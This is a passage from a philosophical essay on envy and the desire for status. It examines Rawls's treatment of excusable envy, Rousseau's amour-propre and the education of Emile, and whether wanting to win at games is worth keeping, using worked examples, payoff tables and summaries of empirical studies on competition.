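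Rawls also expects a just society to give people fewer painful reminders that others have more. The difference principle sets no limit on how much richer the rich may become, but he thinks the right laws and institutions would keep the gaps moderate in practice. The better-off wouldn't flaunt their wealth, and people would mostly compare themselves with others in their own circles. Pearson (2023), in *Warding off the Evil Eye*, finds it highly unrealistic to expect people to live in groups that don't compare themselves with other groups. It is plainly unrealistic for Nadia, who empties the partners' wastebaskets every evening.

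Rawls says least about the third condition. He claims only that a just society would offer constructive alternatives to hostility as much as any other society would. Fair opportunity would help Nadia if she were 25 and wanted to train as a lawyer, but it might do little for her at 60.

Other critics doubt that people would accept Rawls's account of why some earn more. Kuhn de Oliveira discusses Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Aaron Ben-Ze'ev's argument that people at the bottom become envious because they tend to judge their position by what they think they deserve, not by what fair rules entitle them to expect. She replies that this doesn't undermine Rawls's argument, which concerns a society whose members already accept his principles, but that it does show a difficulty in reaching such a society from an unjust one. Her reply protects Rawls's theory but makes it less useful as a prediction. If people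 went on believing that pay measures merit, Nadia and everyone else would still take her low pay as a sign that she had little of it.

### Equal citizenship as a source of status

Rawls expects people in a just society to still care about status, since self-respect depends so much on how we think others value us. He wants to change what status depends on. If it depended on income, one person's gain in status would be another's loss, as in any ranking, and people could not cooperate to increase everyone's self-respect, a situation Rawls calls a great misfortune.

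Rawls's solution is to base self-respect on the rights and liberties of citizens, which everyone can have equally. When Nadia and a partner vote, neither outranks the other. Rawls also uses this to explain why people in a just society wouldn't trade any of their liberty for more money. If Nadia gave up her vote for a higher income, she would lose political power, and everybody would know that the law now treated her as an inferior.

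He admits that this may not fully work, because people's sense of their worth may still depend partly on their job and income. But he thinks this would matter less once everyone's standing as a citizen was secure.

Some unequal societies might avoid envy too. Rawls considers feudal and caste systems in which people believe that nature or God has assigned them their places and compare themselves only with others of the same rank. A low-caste farmer who believed this might feel no envy. Rawls rejects this way of preventing envy because it depends on false beliefs, and he wants principles that people would accept knowing the general facts about their society. Idealized reflection gives a similar reason to discount the farmer's contentment, which might not last once he learned that people had made the system and could change it.

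### Which envy would survive reflection?

Full information would affect Nadia's feelings differently depending on what caused them.

| Why Nadia minds the partners' pay | What full information would do |
|---|---|
| She thinks it proves that they are better people | Remove the feeling, if pay doesn't measure worth |
| She thinks they have cheated her of wages | Confirm her resentment if they have, and remove it if they haven't |
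| People look down on her because she earns less | Confirm that the injury is real |
| She dislikes others having more, whatever the reason | Perhaps nothing, since no belief is mistaken |

According to one argument, envy of other people's money always involves a mistake about the facts. An envious person seems to think both that the richer person doesn't deserve the advantage and that lacking it reflects badly on herself. These thoughts can't both be true, because having less reflects badly on her only if the richer person deserves to have more. On this view, a person who thought clearly would never feel envy about money.

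The article *Excusing Economic Envy* argues otherwise, using Rawls's idea of excusable envy to identify a kind that is neither imprudent nor based on a misdescription. Nadia's case suggests how such envy could arise. She may know that her pay doesn't measure her worth, while the bank clerk, the landlord and her daughter's teacher treat her as if it did. The partners' undeserved wealth can then lower her standing. Learning more about what the people who treat her this way think of her might make her feel worse.

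But full information would also show Nadia what she wanted. If she minded the gap because of how people treated her, she would want them to treat her as an equal, and taking money from the partners would be only one way to bring that about. If people came to treat her as an equal, she would lose her reason for wanting the partners brought down, even if they kept all their money. So excusable envy may survive full information and still disappear when society changes. But if Nadia simply disliked the partners having more than she did, better treatment wouldn't satisfy her.

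She might also learn that she had misunderstood her own motives. Rawls accepts that people often appeal to justice to hide their envy. He suggests checking whether someone applies her principles to cases that don't involve her or, better still, to cases where she would lose by them. If Nadia says it is unfair that one of the partners inherited a house, we could ask whether it would also be unfair for her aunt to leave her one.

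Sigmund Freud made the more radical claim that the sense of justice comes from envy. In Rawls's summary of his account, children who want their parents' attention for themselves learn that fighting over it hurts them, so they settle for equal treatment and come to demand it for everyone. If Freud were right, removing envy might also weaken people's wish for justice. Rawls answers that the children may be asking for attention to which they have an equal claim, in which case they feel resentment rather than envy. Kuhn de Oliveira adds that Rawls's argument for the principles relies on people having a sense of justice, whatever its origin. Her point resembles the earlier one that love and curiosity don't become pointless when we learn how people came to have them, but it doesn't show that people would keep their sense of justice if envy disappeared.

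### Would the remaining differences hurt more?

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that equality might not protect people's self-esteem, because people judge themselves by how they differ from others (*Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, 1974). In his view, if everyone earned the same, they would pay more attention to differences in looks, jobs or wit, and whoever did badly in these would feel it more. His preferred remedy was for people to value many different things.

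Econlib's *Envy* argues that no amount of leveling by governments would be enough to relieve envy, because most advantages, such as a good singing voice, can't be redistributed the way a fortune can.

Nozick's argument also challenges Rawls's idea that equal citizenship can satisfy the need for status. If people value themselves only for what sets them apart, nobody will get much self-esteem from a vote that everyone has.

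Part of the answer is that "self-respect" can mean different things. Cass notes that philosophers distinguish a person's sense that others owe her certain treatment from her sense that she does well by some standard, as in music or athletics. Nozick's argument applies to the second sense. Few people feel proud that a doctor has agreed to treat them, but someone would be humiliated if the doctor treated everyone else in the waiting room and refused her. Equal citizenship can prevent that kind of humiliation without making anybody proud. But Rawls's notion of self-respect also includes confidence in one's abilities, which citizenship can't supply. That confidence has to come from doing things with others who appreciate them.

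Unlike their looks or wit, the wealth of Nadia's neighbors can also raise her rent or determine which school her daughter attends. Making incomes more equal would therefore remove some disadvantages, even if people then compared themselves in other ways.

Pearson thinks Rawls underestimates envy between people of similar standing. As Aristotle observed, we envy our neighbors and equals, because their success suggests that we could have had the same but failed to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes envy as centrally about a rival, and says the envious person might not mind if the good had gone to someone she wasn't competing with. Pearson points out that Rawls wants political parties and businesses to compete. If his society made people more equal and encouraged rivalry, it might produce more envy between equals than other societies do.

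Pearson's main example is ancient Greece, where people competed in everything from athletics and flute playing to eating. In 421 BC, the Athenian politician Nicias negotiated a peace with Sparta. Plutarch reports that Nicias's rival Alcibiades envied him the credit and worked to break the treaty. The war that followed ended in disaster for Athens. Athenians could also vote to send a prominent man into exile, and Plutarch thought they did this mostly to relieve their envy. Rawls's just society couldn't adopt the practice, since exiling people for being too successful would violate their basic liberties.

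These stories show that envy between rivals can do great harm, but not that equality causes more envy. Athens had slaves and lacked most of the protections that Rawls describes. Pearson expects less envy between equals in a despotic state that suppresses political and business competition. But officials who compete for a despot's favor can presumably envy one another as much as political candidates do.

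Pearson also cites research, including a 2018 book by McClendon, as evidence that equality provokes envy. Rawls and Pearson could both be right, since greater equality might make Nadia less envious of the partners and more envious of the cleaner who got the supervisor's job. A study of whether equality reduces anxiety about status would have to measure both kinds of envy. It would also be better to follow the same people as incomes around them became more or less equal than to compare equal and unequal countries, which differ in many other ways.

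### Should the people choosing the principles know about envy?

Tomlin (2008), in *Envy, facts and justice*, argues that Rawls can't consistently keep envy out of the original position. Rawls believes principles of justice should account for facts about human psychology, and he treats envy as if it were one, so the people choosing the principles should know about it.

Rawls could reply that a person can know about envy without feeling it. Theater planners, though calm themselves, put in wide exits because audiences may panic. In the same way, people in the original position could take the envy of future citizens into account without being envious, and in the second part of the argument they do.

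The order still matters. Suppose one set of rules gives the poorest 30 units but harms their self-respect, which is as bad for them as losing 3 units. Another set gives them 28 and does no such harm. People who ignore envy at first will choose the first set. When they later check for envy, they may find that the harm isn't bad enough to make the society unworkable, and keep their choice. But the poorest would be better off with 28 than with the equivalent of 27, so people who considered envy from the start would have chosen the second set.

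Rawls suggests that legislators can avoid this by counting self-respect among the goods of the poorest when they apply the difference principle. Excusable envy then lowers the estimate of how well off the poorest are, so the 30 units would count as 27. He calls this an unwelcome complication and hopes that a just society won't need it. The adjustment accommodates much of Tomlin's point about excusable envy, but still gives no weight to the hostility of someone who has suffered no injury.

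Pearson reports a different criticism, by George Walsh, that Rawls's principles are themselves motivated by envy. Rawls answers that he can justify each feature of the original position without mentioning envy. If he can, Walsh would still have to show that envy is behind the principles.

### Envying the very rich

Jeffrey Green (2013), in *Rawls and the Forgotten Figure of the Most Advantaged*, defends limits on the wealth of the richest citizens, even where they would cost the rich money without making anyone else richer. Such limits resemble the tax that Nadia would vote for out of envy, but Green gives three reasons for them that a follower of Rawls could accept. First, watching the richest helps legislators check that inequalities haven't grown too large to benefit everyone. Second, extreme wealth can threaten the liberties of other citizens. Third, no liberal society can make opportunities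 in education and politics fully equal, and limits on the richest can partly make up for this. Green thinks that any envy involved in supporting such limits is the reasonable kind.

It may not be envy. If the partners can pay for a candidate's campaign and Nadia can't, their wealth reduces her influence, and Rawls's definition of envy applies only when other people's good fortune takes nothing away from us. She would have a reason to limit their wealth even if she liked them. Under full information she would keep this reason if the partners did buy influence, and lose it if a strict law on campaign spending had already stopped them.

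According to Pearson, Green thinks a just society should cultivate envy of the rich, within limits, because it motivates the worst-off to stop the richest from becoming too dominant. In *The Relation of Envy to Distributive Justice*, Harrison Frye (2016) argues more cautiously that ideals of justice should have nothing to do with envy, but that envy can help motivate people to reform an unjust society.

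Kuhn de Oliveira objects that writers who hope to use envy in this way end up agreeing with Schoeck that envy drives demands for equality. Rawls's notion of resentment gives them a better alternative. Citizens who resent an injustice have to explain what is wrong, and their complaint ends once the injustice is corrected. Envious citizens might still want to take money from the rich long after the remaining inequalities had become fair. The two feelings would be hard to separate in a real political movement, though, and people who have been humiliated for years may well feel both.

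She also thinks envy among the poor is rarely the main problem. Richer people who overestimate what they deserve are more likely to cause injustice, because they are better able to change the rules. If the partners came to believe they deserved sixty times Nadia's pay, they could hire lobbyists to get their taxes lowered, whereas Nadia would still have only one vote if she came to believe she deserved half of theirs.

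## Can the need for others' esteem be reformed instead of removed?

If people treated Nadia as an equal, she might stop envying the partners, but she would probably still care what they thought of her. The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778) blamed this concern for much of the misery in social life. Many recent readers think he wanted to reform it rather than remove it, because he also thought people owed some of their best achievements to it.

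### Two kinds of self-love

Rousseau distinguished two kinds of self-love. *Amour de soi* is care for one's own survival and comfort. Nadia acts on it when she eats lunch or puts on a warm coat, and she would have it even if she lived alone on an island. *Amour-propre* is concern with how one compares with others and with their opinions of oneself. Nadia acts on it if she chooses a coat because it won't look cheap beside the partners'.

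Rousseau explains the difference between amour de soi and amour-propre in a note to the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Every animal has amour de soi, and in people it leads to virtue when reason guides it and compassion softens it. Amour-propre arises only in society and leads each person to value himself above everyone else. One English translation calls amour de soi "self-respect", but it is not what Rawls means by self-respect.

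### How people began to compare themselves

In the *Discourse*, Rousseau offers a conjecture about how amour-propre developed. At first, people live alone in the forest and eat what they find under the nearest oak. If a stronger man takes someone's food, the victim feels no more insulted than if a bear had taken it, because he doesn't wonder what the man thinks of him.

People first feel pride in being cleverer than the animals. Later, families settle in huts near one another, and young people begin to prefer some partners to others. Neighbors gather around a large tree to sing and dance, and they notice who does it best. Soon everyone wants to be noticed. The people who attract the most attention become vain, and the others feel shame and envy. An injury now hurts more, because the victim also sees contempt in it, and people take cruel revenge.

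Even so, Rousseau thinks this was the happiest period. Life became much worse when farming and metalworking made people depend on one another's labor. The poor needed help from the rich, and the rich needed the poor to work for them, so everyone had a reason to flatter and deceive. Rousseau claims that in the end the rich valued what they had only because others lacked it. In the terms used earlier, their degree of positionality would be 1.

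Rousseau's story is wrong as prehistory, since our ancestors lived in groups long before anyone built a hut. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau*, Frederick Neuhouser reads the story as a way to separate what is natural in people from what society adds. The case for reform requires only that the same need for esteem can be mild in one society and ruinous in another. That could be true even if people inherit the need, as Frank's evolutionary argument suggests.

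### A vice or a need?

Earlier readers such as Ernst Cassirer and Allan Bloom took amour de soi to be the good kind of self-love and amour-propre the bad kind. Translators encouraged this by using words like "vanity" and "pride" for amour-propre, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Neuhouser's *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love* points out. On this reading, amour-propre is simply a vice, so there is nothing in it to reform.

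In 1988, Nicholas Dent argued that Rousseau objected only to an "inflamed" form of amour-propre. Dent's later article *Rousseau on Amour-Propre* claims that the first rank amour-propre leads us to seek is "man's estate", roughly the standing of a human being among other human beings. Subjecting others is incompatible with having this standing. Joshua Cohen thinks amour-propre becomes dangerous mainly when it turns into a wish to be better off than others. On that reading, a society can contain it by making people more equal and bringing them up to prefer equality.

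In *Rousseau's theodicy of self-love*, Neuhouser (2008) treats amour-propre as a drive to win other people's esteem, approval, admiration or love. He thinks people need this as much as they need food, and that when they can't get it decently, they will do almost anything for it, such as dominating others.

The *Discourse* gives this newer reading some support. It says that the passion for distinguishing ourselves produced "the best and the worst things we possess", including both philosophers and conquerors, but adds that the bad things are many and the good ones very few. *Emile* (1762), Rousseau's book on education, calls amour-propre a useful but dangerous instrument that seldom does good without also doing harm. The political scientist Michael Locke McLendon doubts that people can overcome the inflamed form. So Rousseau seems to have thought part of amour-propre was worth keeping, but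 he wasn't confident that people would manage to keep only that part.

Neuhouser also argues that we shouldn't want to remove the need for others' esteem. Shugyokai's *Avoiding the extirpation of amour proper* (2022) quotes him as saying that without it we would lose love, friendship and affirmation from others. A fully informed person would have good reason to keep a desire on which her friendships depended. But this is a better argument for keeping the need for esteem than for keeping the desire for rank, because Nadia's friends can be fond of her without thinking she is better than her sister.

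Neuhouser also claims, in a passage quoted in *Rousseau and the Minimal Self*, that rationality, morality and freedom would all be impossible without amour-propre. If so, nobody could reflect ideally on the desire for esteem without having had it. This is plausible up to a point, since someone who wants esteem has to imagine how she looks to others, and may learn to question her own opinions by doing so. But she might not need the desire afterward, just as a girl who learns to read for praise can keep reading without it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that Rousseau comes close to defining reason as the point of view of a citizen, which rules out a rational loner from the start.

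### Wanting to be equal

Neuhouser says that amour-propre is relative in two ways. A person who has it wants a certain standing compared with others, and that standing consists in what others think of her. A safe, dry house is enough to satisfy amour de soi, while amour-propre requires that the house compare well with the neighbors' houses and that the neighbors see that it does.

Wanting a certain standing compared with others need not mean wanting a higher one, because a person can want to be equal. Suppose the receptionist at a law firm says good morning to everyone in the same way, and Nadia likes this because it puts her on a level with the partners. If the receptionist starts standing up when a partner comes in, Nadia loses the equality she wanted, even though the receptionist still greets her exactly as before.

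Let N be Nadia's standing and P a partner's. If each wants to be above the other, they want

N > P and P > N,

which is impossible. If each wants only to be no lower than the other, they want

N ≥ P and P ≥ N,

which is possible, but only if N = P. So a desire for equal standing is still a desire for rank, but it need not set people against each other.

Someone who wants to be no lower than others might still be happy to be higher. If the receptionist began to rise for Nadia but not for the partners, Nadia might enjoy it. She would object only if she wanted everyone to have equal standing. Dent's description of amour-propre requires something closer to this wish for equality, since the standing he describes excludes subjecting others.

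### The same people under different conditions

Kolodny (2010), in *The Explanation of Amour-Propre*, uses the term "thesis of possible goodness" for Rousseau's claim that people who become wicked under present conditions would be good under others. Kolodny thinks it is surprisingly hard to describe even a possible psychology that would explain this. He tries to reconstruct one that is at least consistent with what Rousseau says, but thinks the attempt is valuable mainly for showing how deep the tension is between Rousseau's optimism and his pessimism.

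In the *Discourse*, people have practical reasons to care about their comparative standing. They compete for partners, and later they need others to think well of them to make a living. But Rousseau also says that the contempt behind an injury often hurts more than the injury itself, which suggests that people come to want regard for its own sake.

Lena and Tom, the colleagues who worked extra hours to outdo each other, show how one desire might produce both good and bad behavior. In the earlier example, getting ahead added 2, falling behind subtracted 2, and working the extra hours subtracted 1. Now suppose they only mind falling behind, so getting ahead adds nothing.

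| | Tom works moderately | Tom works extra |
|---|---|---|
| Lena works moderately | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Lena works extra | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Lena does best by working moderately if she expects Tom to, and by working extra if she expects him to do that. Let p be the probability she gives to his working extra. Her expected payoff is 3 − 2p from working moderately and 2 from working extra, so she will work extra if p is more than one half. The same two people could live contentedly together or wear each other out, depending on what each expects of the other. A promise to work moderately, which was useless when both wanted to be ahead, would now be enough to keep them both working moderately if they trusted each other.

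This doesn't explain everything Rousseau describes. Lena races only to avoid falling behind, whereas Rousseau's civilized people have a restless craving for superiority. She might acquire that craving after years of racing, as the miser came to love money. Returning to the happier outcome would then be harder, since she would have a reason to work extra even if Tom didn't.

One person who craves being ahead can also make things worse for people who don't. If Tom still wants to be ahead, he will work extra whatever Lena does, so she will work extra too. A reform of amour-propre therefore has to reach nearly everyone or protect the people it reaches from those it doesn't.

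### Emile's education

*Emile* describes how a tutor might bring up an imaginary boy so that his amour-propre never becomes inflamed. The tutor first delays comparison with others. Once Emile begins to reason, the tutor gives him no rivals, even in running. He notes how far Emile can jump and how much he can carry, and compares the results only with the previous year's, so Emile can want to improve without wanting to beat anyone.

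The delay can't last past puberty, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a boy starts to see himself as having rivals for the favor of girls and women. The tutor can't stop Emile from comparing himself with others, but he can influence whom the boy compares himself with first. He keeps Emile away from palaces and splendid parties, which would make him envious, and shows him people who are poor, ill or grieving.

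Rousseau's Emile pities people who suffer because he knows that he could suffer in the same ways. Pity is also partly pleasant, since he is glad that he isn't suffering as they are. He still compares himself with others, but the comparison makes him want to help them instead of outdo them. He also learns from history that powerful people are often unhappy, so he has less reason to envy them.

Rousseau saw that this could lead Emile to think he is wiser and better than all these unhappy people, and pride of that kind would be as bad as envy. The tutor therefore lets Emile make embarrassing mistakes, such as trusting flatterers and cheats, until he learns that he is as foolish as other people. If this works, Emile sees himself as one vulnerable human being among others. He still cares about his standing, but he wants a kind of standing that everybody can share.

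*Pity and Human Weakness* (Warner 2016) includes a passage from the *Discourse* in which pity softens amour-propre. In the *Discourse*, Rousseau describes pity as something people have before they reflect, and complains that philosophers reason themselves out of it by arguing that a stranger's troubles don't concern them. In *Emile*, reflection helps, since the boy has to understand other people's lives before he can pity them properly.

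However, Emile's education isn't idealized reflection, because unlike someone who goes through Brandt's procedure, he has a tutor who arranges nearly everything he sees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many critics find the tutor somewhat sinister because he gives his pupil the illusion of free choice. It also raises the question of who educated the tutor, since it is hard to see how the first person with healthy amour-propre came about if only such a person can produce another.

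The tutor's defender can say that every child's desires come from an upbringing the child didn't choose, including the desires of children whose parents taught them to come first. Emile could judge his upbringing as an adult, once he knew what the tutor had done. He might be angry and still be glad that he didn't envy people. But the method works by preventing the craving for superiority, so it offers little to Marta, an adult who already wants to pass Paul.

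### Equal citizens

Rousseau's *The Social Contract*, published in the same year as *Emile*, describes a state in which citizens obey only the "general will", roughly what they want together as citizens for the common good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a law must come from all the citizens, apply to all of them, and name no one. A partner in Nadia's firm couldn't propose a law that excused him from taxes, just as Yudkowsky's Dennis couldn't recommend himself as owner of the world. The partner could still propose excusing everyone with an income like his. Rousseau therefore also wanted citizens to live in broadly similar circumstances, so that a law would affect them all in much the same way.

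Such a state would give every citizen a standing that no rival could take away, which is close to Rawls's later idea of basing self-respect on equal citizenship. It would also protect people from depending on the will of any particular person, which could change what esteem is worth. Rousseau thought that the powerful could never be satisfied with admiration from people who needed them. If a partner can fire Nadia, her laughter tells him little about whether his jokes are funny. If her job were safe, she might laugh less, but he could trust that she meant it.

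Full information could therefore give someone a reason to give up power over others if he wants their sincere admiration, but not if he only wants them to bow.

The political remedy also has problems. Good laws require good citizens, but people who grew up under bad laws won't be good citizens yet. Rousseau's solution is a wise "legislator" who founds the state and inspires people to think of themselves as members of one community. But as with the tutor, someone must first have educated the legislator. The political remedy may also replace rivalry between citizens with rivalry between states. The wish for one's own country to come first wouldn't cancel out among its citizens, just as a majority's wish to rank above a minority wouldn't.

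Rousseau's equal citizens were also all men. In Geneva, where Rousseau was born, only a small minority of residents were citizens. A Genevan watchmaker who was proud of being any other citizen's equal may have been proud partly because most of his neighbors weren't citizens. One could test this by making everyone a citizen and seeing whether he valued that equality less.

### Does respect satisfy a wish for admiration?

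Marta's vote already counts as much as Paul's, and nobody treats her as his inferior. She still wants to be the most cited soil chemist. Equal respect can't satisfy that desire, because people owe it to everybody and she wants to be singled out for admiration.

Timothy O'Hagan and Andrew Chitty reject Cohen's reading partly for this kind of reason. They think the wish to be better off than others is only part of what is wrong with inflamed amour-propre, and that equality alone can't cure it. Neuhouser agrees that equal respect is essential but not enough. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, on his reading a healthy society may need significant inequalities, including practices in which people can compete to be recognized as the best at something. People will also look for relationships in which someone values them above everyone else, which two people in love can give each other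 but a father can't give to all three of his daughters.

Rousseau didn't want to abolish distinctions. In a note to the *Discourse*, he says that a state should rank its citizens by the services they have done for it. He leaves judgments of personal merit to public opinion, because he thinks magistrates would have too much power if they made them.

The best defense of equal respect is that it changes what people lose when others outdo them. In the version of Lena and Tom's contest where both want to get ahead, suppose that 1.5 of the 2 they lose by falling behind comes from other people treating them as inferior. If everyone respected them equally, whoever fell behind would lose only 0.5. When Tom works extra, Lena would then get 2 by working extra too, but 2.5 by working moderately. When Tom works moderately, she would get 4 by working extra and 3 by working moderately too. So in a stable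 outcome, one of them works extra and gets 4, while the other works moderately and gets 2.5. Without equal respect, both work extra and get 2 each.

They still want to get ahead, but neither has to keep competing out of fear. They could still clash if each expected the other to give way. The result also depends on how much of the pain of losing comes from disrespect. If all of Marta's disappointment comes from not being first, respect won't reduce it, and she may keep working on Sundays.

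### The old desire or a new one?

Someone could say that Rousseau's remedies replace the desire for rank rather than reform it. Suppose that Marta wants to be above Paul today, and that after years in a better society she wants only to be no lower than anyone else. If she and Paul tied, only the second desire could be satisfied. On this view, she has a different desire, and calling the change a reform only makes it sound gentler.

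The best reply is that both desires come from the same need for recognition, and that seeking superiority is only one way of trying to meet it. If Lonnie, the dehydrated traveler, stopped wanting milk and asked for clear liquids, he would still want to feel better, as he did before. Similarly, Marta may want to outrank Paul because she once learned that people ignored everyone except the winner. If so, she could stop wanting to outrank him without giving up what she cared about.

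This reply probably works for some people and not others. We could find out by giving people secure respect and seeing whether they still want to be ahead. If they lose interest, they wanted superiority as a means to recognition, and the reform has met their need. Otherwise, it has at best added a new desire to the old one. The money-burning experiments hint that both kinds of people exist, since most burners behaved as if they only minded being behind, while a few may have wanted to be further ahead.

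## Is the wish to win at games a desire for rank worth keeping?

Irene and Hugo play chess every Thursday. Each tries hard to beat the other, and both are glad afterward that they played. They respect each other whoever wins, so neither is trying to win in order to gain respect. They would miss their games if they stopped, whereas Lena and Tom, the colleagues who worked extra hours to outdo each other, would both have been better off without their contest.

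### Unnecessary obstacles

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants her ball in the hole and could carry it there, but she accepts rules that forbid this because she couldn't play golf without them. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also does things the hard way, but he isn't playing a game, since he would rather use the machine.

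We can describe a ball in a hole without mentioning golf, but Suits says, in a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, that we can describe winning only in terms of the game in question. Success in a game doesn't have to involve rank, since a golfer can try to break par and a climber can try to reach a summit. But a sprinter aims to cross the line before the others, and Irene can't checkmate Hugo unless he loses.

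Suits thought that playing games was the best thing people could do for its own sake. He imagined a utopia where people have everything they need without working, and argued that games would be their main pursuit. One inhabitant could order a house by telepathy but builds it by carpentry because that takes more skill. Bostrom also expects that sports and games could help occupy people in his "solved world". If they are right, some people will still want to win even when winning brings no money, food or security.

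### Why a difficult game might be worth playing

In the first half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues more modestly that playing games well is one good among many, and that it is good because it is difficult. We count building a successful business as an achievement but not tying a shoelace. He thinks this is largely because building a business is harder.

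In Hurka's simple model of how much an achievement is worth, each goal a person achieves counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose Irene traps Hugo's king by winning his bishop and taking control of the center, and each of these takes two smaller steps. The four small steps are worth 1 each, the two middle goals 3 each and the win 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected successes would be worth only 7. If Irene achieves every goal except trapping the king, she still has 10.

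Hugo matters because he makes the win hard, and none of the 17 units comes from ranking above him. If he moved his pieces at random, Irene would still come first, but she would hardly have achieved anything. A player who values winning for Hurka's reason therefore wants a strong opponent, whereas someone who only wants to be ahead would be happy with a weak one.

Hurka also thinks it is good to love a good thing for what makes it good, so a golfer who enjoys the difficulty gains something that one who plays only for money doesn't. In the second half of the work, Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play, not achievement. Hurka ranks excellence in games below equally difficult work that helps people, and says we should admire the chess champion Garry Kasparov less than we admire Nelson Mandela.

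### Wanting to win for the sake of the struggle

In *Competition as Cooperation*, Nguyen (2017) describes "striving play", in which a person takes up the aim of winning because she values the struggle it makes possible. Playing because one values winning is usually called "achievement play".

A striving player still tries to win. If Irene moved carelessly because the result didn't matter, neither she nor Hugo would get a good game. Nguyen says he usually makes himself care about winning only until the game ends. He calls this kind of aim a disposable end.

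So while they play, Irene really wants to beat Hugo, and her wish conflicts with his. But she takes up the wish for the sake of something they can both have. Full information wouldn't remove the wish, because it doesn't depend on a mistake. Unlike Smith's poor man's son, who expected too much of a palace, Irene knows that beating Hugo won't change her life, and she enjoys trying anyway.

### The club championship

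Suppose that Irene and Hugo meet in the final of their club's championship, and Irene wins with probability p. If they care only about the title, worth 10 to each, her expected value is 10p and his is 10(1 − p). If they care only about having a good struggle, a close match is best for both. We can model this simply by giving each of them 20p(1 − p). The table lists Irene's expected value first.

| Irene's chance of winning | Both want the struggle | Both want the title |
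|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 0.75 | 3.75, 3.75 | 7.5, 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8, 1.8 | 9, 1 |

In an even match, every player can expect 5. Suppose a grandmaster offers Hugo secret lessons that would raise his chance of winning to 0.9. If he and Irene want the title, he gains 4 by accepting and she loses 4. If she took lessons too, their chances would be even again and they would both have taken the lessons for nothing, as with Lena and Tom's extra hours. If they want the struggle, Hugo's lessons would leave each of them 3.2 worse off, so he would refuse. In a similar example from Nguyen, he and his wife are equally good at racquetball, and he turns down free lessons from a professional because they would make him too strong an opponent for her.

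Suppose Hugo is due to play Irene in the final, her bus is late, and the rules let him claim the title after an hour. If he wants the title, he will hope for heavy traffic, but if he wants the struggle, he may wait longer than he has to.

Most players probably care about both. If Irene adds the two values together, she gets 20p(1 − p) + 10p, which is largest when p is 0.75, so she would like an opponent she beats three times in four. Hugo would like the same, and they can't both have that when they play each other. If the title mattered only a fifth as much to them, each would prefer to win 55 percent of the time, and an even match would nearly suit them both.

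A striving player can also get a good game from someone who cares only about winning. Nguyen describes an unpleasant guest who ruins everyone's conversation until Nguyen brings out a board game. The guest then tries to destroy the other players, and they enjoy fighting back. Outside games, as Lena found with Tom, one person who craves being ahead can force others to compete when they don't want to.

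But the players have to suit the game and each other. Nguyen imagines an expert martial artist who seeks out cocky beginners, gets their consent to a fight and humiliates them. He keeps to the rules but gives them nothing they value. So consent to a contest doesn't show that the loser will be glad of it.

### Do opponents help each other become excellent?

The philosopher Robert Simon, whose view Nguyen discusses, thinks opponents cooperate more directly. He sees sport as a mutual quest for excellence. Players develop and display their abilities by testing themselves against one another, and a win is only a sign that someone has played excellently. An article from Santa Clara University describes a similar attitude among tennis players who tap their rackets against their palms to applaud an opponent's shot.

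If Simon is right, athletes really want to be good rather than to outrank others, and any number of people can be good. But Nguyen points out that a basketball player with an easy shot takes it, although a harder one would show more skill and teach her more. If she and her opponents were only helping each other improve, they would take turns setting one another challenges, as teammates do in training. The philosopher Scott Kretchmar objects that athletes want to have won, and that talk of cooperation sounds like something losers say afterward.

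Nguyen's own account fits the basketball player, because striving players do try to win once the game starts. It also distinguishes wanting the struggle from wanting excellence. Nguyen imagines a drug that erases whatever a badminton player has learned in the past month. A player who wants to excel would refuse it, but one who loves the early stages of learning might take it every month.

Hemmingsen (2020) rejects both Simon's and Nguyen's accounts and instead uses the political theorist Carl Schmitt's distinction between personal and public enemies.

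### Does competition do harm?

Alfie Kohn's *No Contest* (1986) criticizes competition itself, not only its excesses, and defines it as an arrangement in which one person can succeed only if others fail. *Notes on “No contest”* (2019), a reader's summary, includes his distinction between structural competition, which is set by the rules, and intentional competition, which is a person's wish to win. Irene and Hugo's chess is structurally competitive even if neither cares about the result the next day. In *Fun & Fitness Without Competition* (1990), Kohn argues that the structure matters even among friends, since a tennis player has to hit the ball where the other can't reach it.

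Kohn (1987) bases his claims about performance in *The Case Against Competition* on a review of studies published between 1924 and 1980. Children learned better by cooperating than by competing in 65 of the studies and worse in 8, with no significant difference in 36. This is good evidence for cooperation in classrooms, but it doesn't show that competing is worse than working alone.

Later research is less favorable to Kohn. Murayama and Elliot (2012), in *The competition–performance relation*, combined earlier studies and found no noteworthy relation between competition and performance. A further analysis suggested that competition helps performance by making people try to do better than others, but also harms it by making them try not to do worse, and that these effects cancel out. A group can more easily satisfy everyone's wish not to fall behind than everyone's wish to be ahead, but the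 wish not to fall behind seems to make people perform worse.

*Rivalry and performance* (2022) combined 18 papers, with 26,215 observations, on people who compete repeatedly, as Irene and Hugo do. It found that rivalry is associated with better performance, more reliably for individuals than for groups. Some of this association may arise because people who are already good and ambitious are more likely to acquire rivals.

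Kohn's other main charge is that competition damages relationships. He says it would be irrational to trust someone who gains from our failure, and that competing makes people less generous. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested a related claim by having 45 research teams each design an online experiment in which some people competed and others didn't. Most teams measured cheating, generosity or gifts to charity. Across 18,123 participants, competition worsened moral behavior by 0.085 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147).

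The effect is small. If behavior follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who didn't compete would behave better than a randomly chosen competitor about 52 percent of the time. The results also varied a good deal with the design. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.185 around the average, so if they also follow a bell curve, competition would slightly improve behavior in roughly a third of such experiments. The participants were strangers in a brief online task, so we can't learn much from these experiments about friends who have played each other for years.

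Kohn's argument about trust applies to two players who want only the title, because Hugo gains when Irene fails, but not to two striving players, who both gain from a good game. However, not everyone can set aside the aim of winning. Kohn once appeared on television with Kyle, a seven-year-old tennis champion, who told an audience member that he felt "ashamed" when he lost.

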